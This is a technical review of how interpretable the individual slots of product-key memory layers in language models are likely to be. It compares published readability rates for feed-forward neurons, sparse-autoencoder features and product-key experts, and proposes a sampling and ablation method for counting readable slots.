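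Researchers could test the surface-pattern hypothesis on a pretrained product-key memory by measuring how well the last two or three tokens predict which slots it reads. They could also use the Word-in-Context pairs to test whether the slots change when a word stays the same but its meaning changes, preferably with only words that appear in both same-meaning and different-meaning pairs.

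## How often a single slot has a readable meaning

No known study draws a random sample of slots from a pretrained product-key or Meta memory layer, labels them and reports how many are readable. One may exist in an appendix or a thesis, but neither Lample and colleagues nor Berges and colleagues give such a figure. The closest thing to labelled slots is the log in *Fast-weight Product Key Memory*, which covers 96 reads behind a single answer, from a memory the model had just written.

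An estimate for pretrained slots therefore has to start from other units, mainly feed-forward neurons and the tiny experts in models that route with product keys. Many published labels for these units come from examples that researchers picked for display. Such examples show that readable units can exist, but estimating how common they are requires a random sample.

### Neurons labelled by people

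In 2020, Geva and colleagues drew 10 random keys from each of 16 feed-forward layers. For each of the 160 keys, they collected the 25 training excerpts that activated it most, and one graduate student looked for patterns shared by at least three of the excerpts. Every key had at least one such pattern.

This result is weaker than it sounds. The average key had 3.6 patterns, which together covered 65–80% of its excerpts. If no excerpt fitted two patterns, the average pattern covered about five of the 25 excerpts. A unit is readable if one short description predicts when it responds, and many of these keys would probably fail that test. The students also saw only the excerpts that produced the strongest responses, and they didn't check their patterns on new text.

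In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow, such as a shared last word, while more of the patterns in layers 10 to 16 were topics. To check this, the team removed single tokens from the excerpts for 1,600 random keys. Removing the last token weakened the response less in the upper layers than in the lower ones. If slots follow the same trend, a memory layer in the middle of a model should contain some of both kinds of pattern.

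The labels for values came from vocabulary projection. In 2022, Geva and colleagues sampled 10 value vectors per layer from the same 16-layer model and from a 12-layer GPT-2. They asked annotators to find concepts shared by at least four of each vector's top 30 tokens. In GPT-2, 37% of the tokens fitted a concept. In the 16-layer model, 55.1% did, compared with 22.7% for random vectors.

These are shares of tokens, so they give only a minimum for the share of vectors with a concept. A vector without a concept adds nothing to the average, and a vector with one adds at most its full 30 tokens. At least 37% of the GPT-2 vectors and 55% of the others must therefore have had a concept, but the true figures could be close to 100%. Random vectors averaged about half a concept each, so finding a concept is not strong evidence that training put it there. The team thinks its figures are underestimates,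 because people miss patterns in rare words and word fragments shown without context.

The 2020 study also shows how much the results depend on which values are chosen. Values rarely predicted the token that follows their key's strongest excerpt. The team then picked the 100 values with the most confident predictions in the whole model. For 46 of these, the value's top token matched the next token in at least one of the key's 50 strongest excerpts. This test was also easier, because the first used only the single strongest excerpt. The published examples range from a value that predicts "part" correctly for 92% of its key's excerpts to one that predicts "jail" correctly for 4%.

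### Neurons compared with sparse autoencoders

The most useful rate comes from Ye and colleagues, who compared ordinary neurons with the features of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder, the separately trained network mentioned earlier, turns each vector $x$ into a list of feature activations $f$, most of which are zero, and then rebuilds the vector from them:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(xW_{\mathrm{enc}}+b_{\mathrm{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=fW_{\mathrm{dec}}+b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

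Training rewards a close match between $\hat x$ and $x$ and penalises using many features at once, in the hope that concepts that share neurons will end up in separate features. A transcoder has the same form, but it takes a feed-forward layer's input and is trained to approximate that layer's output.

Ye and colleagues took 50 random units of each kind from layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B. They also included a version of the ordinary layer that keeps only the ten most active neurons for each token. Without knowing where each unit came from, one member of the team looked at the ten texts that activated it most strongly, drawn from 200 million tokens of web text.

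| Units | Surface pattern | Concept | No clear pattern | Readable | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 | 28% | ±12 |
| Feed-forward neurons, top ten only | 9 | 9 | 32 | 36% | ±13 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 6 | 9 | 35 | 30% | ±13 |
| Transcoder | 16 | 11 | 23 | 54% | ±14 |

"Readable" here covers both surface patterns and concepts. The margins of error reflect only the sample size. With 50 units each, the first three rates are too close to tell apart. The gap between transcoder features and ordinary neurons is probably real, but it comes mostly from surface patterns.

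For all four rates, the annotator judged only what activates a unit, not what the unit does to the output. The share of ordinary neurons that are readable in both respects is therefore probably lower than 28%. A second annotator might also have used a different standard for what counts as readable.

This result differs from the 100% reported in 2020 largely because the two studies asked different questions. The 2020 study asked whether at least three of 25 texts had anything in common, while the other asked for a clear overall pattern in ten. The models and layers also differed, but the wording of the instructions could easily change the count of readable slots just as much.

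Automated scores are harder to turn into a rate of readable neurons. On the test of descriptions explained earlier, where 1 is perfect, ordinary neurons averaged 0.710, sparse-autoencoder features 0.782, and neurons in a network with random weights 0.679. A neuron with random weights can still respond more to some words than to others, so a description listing those words will predict part of its activity. A score of 0.7 therefore doesn't mean that 70% of neurons are readable, or even that the average neuron is much more readable than a random one.

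Even within one layer, the share of readable neurons depends on which ones are sampled. The transcoder had a feature with nearly the same output direction for 5.7% of the layer's neurons, and 23 of 50 neurons sampled from this group were readable. It had nothing similar for another 41% of the neurons, and 9 of 50 sampled from that group were readable. The overall rate for the layer is nearer 28%, so a researcher who labels only the units that two methods agree on would overestimate it at 46%.

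### Units that a model reaches through product keys

PEER's entries are the most like slots in how they are addressed, but the PEER paper measures only how often the model uses them. A model with about a million entries and batch normalisation used every entry at least once on its test text, with a KL divergence from even use of 1.06. That is equivalent to using about 363,000 entries evenly, which is fairly close to the figure for the best million-slot table of 2019.

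PEER entries would be easier to label than memory-layer slots, for two reasons. First, PEER's eight heads share one set of product keys, so each entry has a single key, although each head still uses its own query. Second, an entry selected only to fill a place in the lookup can still contribute almost nothing, depending on its input vector and the activation function. A slot's softmax weight alone determines how much it contributes, apart from the gate in Meta's design. A high readability rate for PEER would therefore not carry over directly to memory layers.

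Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *MONET*, set out to build experts that each have one meaning. Every layer has 262,144 experts, which the model assembles from two sets of 512 parts. In one version, the expert in row $i$ and column $j$ computes

$$E_{ij}(x)=V_j\,\sigma(U_ix+b_i)+c_j$$

so experts in the same row share their first stage and experts in the same column share their second. In a product-key memory, slots share only parts of their keys. Monet's training also includes a term that rewards the router for concentrating on one choice, which memory layers don't have.

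The published examples include experts labelled "Chemical Compounds", "U.S. States" and "Bayesian", but some labels fit loosely. Seven of the ten strongest tokens for the "Bay Areas" expert are the word "Water", in names such as the San Diego County Water Authority. The "Chemical Compounds" expert also responds to "Formula F1" and to the hormones T3 and T4, so "a letter followed by a number" may be a better description. The team also asked the model itself to describe an expert that responds to "cartilage". None of the four printed answers mentions cartilage, and two describe a thin membrane.

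Park and colleagues also counted experts as specialised in one of 14 subjects, such as biology, if their routing probability for that subject was at least twice that for any other. On average, 2.2% of experts qualified for each subject, or about 31% in total. In a comparable Llama-style model, an average of 6% of ordinary neurons qualified per subject, which would be about 84% in total if no neuron counted twice. The team takes the higher figure as a sign of entangled features. Specialising in a subject is a much looser criterion than having a readable meaning, so these percentages don't measure how many experts or neurons are readable.

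Deleting the experts for one subject lowered the model's accuracy in that subject by 0.4 to 5.5 points, with an average of 2.7, and mostly changed its accuracy in other subjects by a point or less. The model scored only about 35% on these four-option questions before any deletion, so 2.7 points is about a quarter of its lead over guessing. In a version trained on code, deleting the experts for one programming language lowered the score in that language by 9 to 31 points and in the others by about 1 to 2. This is good evidence that training separated the subjects. But each deletion removed thousands of experts per layer, and the result could be the same even if each biology expert, for example, were a mixture of several biology topics. The main text doesn't report how often a randomly chosen expert has a readable meaning.

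EleutherAI, a research group, trained transcoders with and without product keys on three layers of SmolLM 2, a small language model, and tested 200 random features from each transcoder. Llama 3.1 70B described each feature from texts at ten levels of activation, then used the description to identify which texts and which highlighted words activated it. The product-key features scored slightly higher throughout. EleutherAI's post plots average scores but doesn't give the number of readable features.

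This is the best evidence that half-keys don't by themselves make units unreadable. However, features in the same group, presumably those that share a half-key, had more similar descriptions than features from different groups, so a description may fit a whole group fairly well without picking out any one feature. The transcoders also differ from memory layers because they learn to copy the output of an existing layer, and because their features add nothing when they score zero or less.

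### Would slots be easier to read than neurons?

A feed-forward layer often uses a large share of its neurons for a single token, while a memory layer with a million slots reads about 0.01% of them. Because the memory layer has so many slots and uses so few at once, there is less pressure during training for one slot to serve several unrelated functions.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) supports this reasoning by comparing dense and mixture-of-experts models. It trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to detect a concept from the activity of $k$ neurons. If a concept is spread over many neurons, probe accuracy should be low at $k=1$ and rise as $k$ grows. In the mixture-of-experts models, one neuron was often nearly enough to detect a concept, while probes on the dense models did poorly at $k=1$.

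However, probing finds the neuron that best matches a chosen concept, while a readability rate is the share of randomly sampled neurons that have a readable meaning. If 100 of a layer's 10,000 neurons perfectly matched the 100 concepts tested, every probe would succeed even if the other 9,900 had no readable meaning.

Ye and colleagues found less benefit from sparsity and size. Keeping only the ten most active neurons raised the hand-labelled rate from 28% to 36%, a change well within the margin of error, and those neurons accounted for only 16% of the variance in the layer's output. Across models, wider feed-forward layers did not consistently do better on the RAVEL editing tests. But these models were trained to use all their neurons, and a model trained from the start to read a few slots at a time could behave differently.

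However, it is harder to describe when the layer reads a slot because each value has several keys, slots share half-keys, and the layer must always choose $k$ slots. Slots also act together, which is a further problem that adding more slots doesn't remove.

*Interpretable by Construction*, an undated status report on a model that builds on PEER and Monet, presents single-meaning experts as a goal that the project has not yet reached. A commenter on the post worries that a model trained only to predict text can always lower its error by packing more meanings into combinations of features. In the commenter's example, one feature alone means "dog", another alone means "cat", and both together mean "bird". The commenter suggests training against a fixed target, as sparse autoencoders do. EleutherAI's transcoders had such a target, so they may have avoided a problem that pretrained memory layers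 would face.

A memory layer can produce this effect just by adding values. Suppose two slots favour three tokens as follows, and the layer reads each with a weight of a half:

| | "dog" | "cat" | "bird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot P | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Slot Q | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Half of each | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

Labelling each slot by its top token would not reveal that the slots together produce "bird". Up to 128 slots are used for each token, so many such combinations are possible.

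The post proposes testing whether the model uses any two experts together about as often as their individual rates predict, as it should if experts have separate meanings. For slots, this test would raise too many false alarms. Half-keys make neighbouring slots appear together whatever their values contain, and a slot for hospitals and a slot for nurses would often appear together even if both were perfectly readable. A better test would check whether the output of a pair differs from what the two slots' descriptions predict.

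About a third seems a reasonable starting guess for the share of slots with a clear pattern in when the layer reads them, based only on similar rates for neurons and autoencoder features. A true figure of 10% or 60% would not be very surprising. The share that also have a predictable effect, the other half of the definition, must be lower, and there is no good rate for neurons on which to base a guess.

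### How to count readable slots

A proper count would start by recording every slot's reads over a large corpus. If the model reads a slot once in ten million tokens, collecting 100 contexts for it takes about a billion tokens. The results should list slots that the model never reads as a separate group, since an annotator would have no contexts to label.

The researcher would then draw a random sample of slots with different rates of use. Each slot needs four sets of contexts in a basic memory layer, one per head, and twelve in Memory+. If each set has a clear pattern but no single description covers them all, the slot should fail the strict test, though the rate for single heads would be worth reporting too.

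The contexts should also include both weak and strong reads. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) describes a method that takes about 1,000 texts from the top 1% of a neuron's activations, sorts them into five clusters and has a language model describe each cluster. One GPT-2 XL neuron that OpenAI had called "possibly monosemantic" responded to quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles. A description based only on the few strongest texts would probably miss some of these.

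Allowing five descriptions makes success easier, however. PRISM scores a description by how often the neuron is more active on a text that fits it than on an unrelated text, so guessing gives 0.5. The best of a neuron's five descriptions scored 0.85 on average. With descriptions borrowed from other neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65. Averaged over all five, the real descriptions scored 0.65 and the borrowed ones 0.52. Any count of readable slots needs the same control, and if the count accepts the best of several descriptions, the control must too.

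People who label slots by hand need a control too. The researcher could mix in fake slots, whose texts come from many different real ones. Suppose annotators call 40% of real slots and 10% of fake ones readable. If they recognise every truly readable slot and are fooled by unreadable slots as often as by fakes, the corrected rate is

$$\frac{0.40-0.10}{1-0.10}\approx 33\%$$

The next step is to test the description on unseen text. Because reads are rare, a test with equal numbers of reads and non-reads can make a poor description look accurate. Suppose the layer reads a slot once every 8,192 tokens, the average in Lin and colleagues' model, and a description correctly predicts 90% of those reads but gives a false alarm at 1% of other tokens. It would be right 94.5% of the time on the balanced test. In ordinary text, it would give about 82 false alarms per 0.9 correct predictions, so only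 about 1% of its predicted reads would happen. The test should therefore include ordinary text, and also texts where the layer reads a neighbour in the same row or column but not the slot itself. Without the neighbour texts, a description of a half-key could be mistaken for a description of the slot.

The last step is to delete the slot by setting its value to zero, then check whether the effect matches the description. If the slot is described as favouring drinks, the probability of "tea" and "coffee" should fall at unseen reads of the slot, and by more than it does after deleting another slot with a similar weight at the same position. A single slot's effect may be small, so this comparison needs many reads. If the probabilities don't change, deleting the slot together with those the layer usually reads alongside it would show whether they hold copies.

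With a random sample of 200 slots, of which 40% turn out to be readable, the 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.4\times 0.6}{200}}\approx 0.068$$

or about 7 points. The size of the table hardly matters, so 200 slots would do as well for 64 million as for 262,144. Halving the margin would take 800.

That rate counts every slot equally, but the model uses some slots more than others. The following table is invented, but its unevenness (a KL of about 1.0) is close to what Lample and colleagues measured for a million slots.

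| Slots | Share of table | Share of reads | Readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily read | 5% | 50% | 10% |
| Moderately read | 45% | 45% | 30% |
| Rarely read | 50% | 5% | 52% |
| All, counted equally | | | 40% |
| All, weighted by reads | | | 21% |

Here 40% of the slots are readable, but only 21% of reads go to a readable slot. If the heavily read slots were the readable ones, the second rate, which weights slots by how often they are read, would be higher than the first. Both are worth reporting, because the first describes the table after training, while the second is closer to how much of what the layer does in use a person could follow. Weighting by the size of each slot's contribution would be closer still. In *MoME*, for example, the memory added most in the first and especially the last layers and much less in between, so equal numbers of reads did not mean equal influence.

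The sampling method should depend on which rate is being estimated. A uniform sample of 200 slots from this table would include only about ten heavily read ones, and the weighted rate would have a margin of error of about 10 points. Drawing a third of the sample from each group would reduce that margin to about 6 points and raise the margin for the plain rate only from 7 points to 8.

The labelling itself would take one person roughly three working weeks. Annotators in the 2022 study took 8.5 minutes per value vector, and at that pace, four sets of contexts for each of 200 slots would take about 113 hours.
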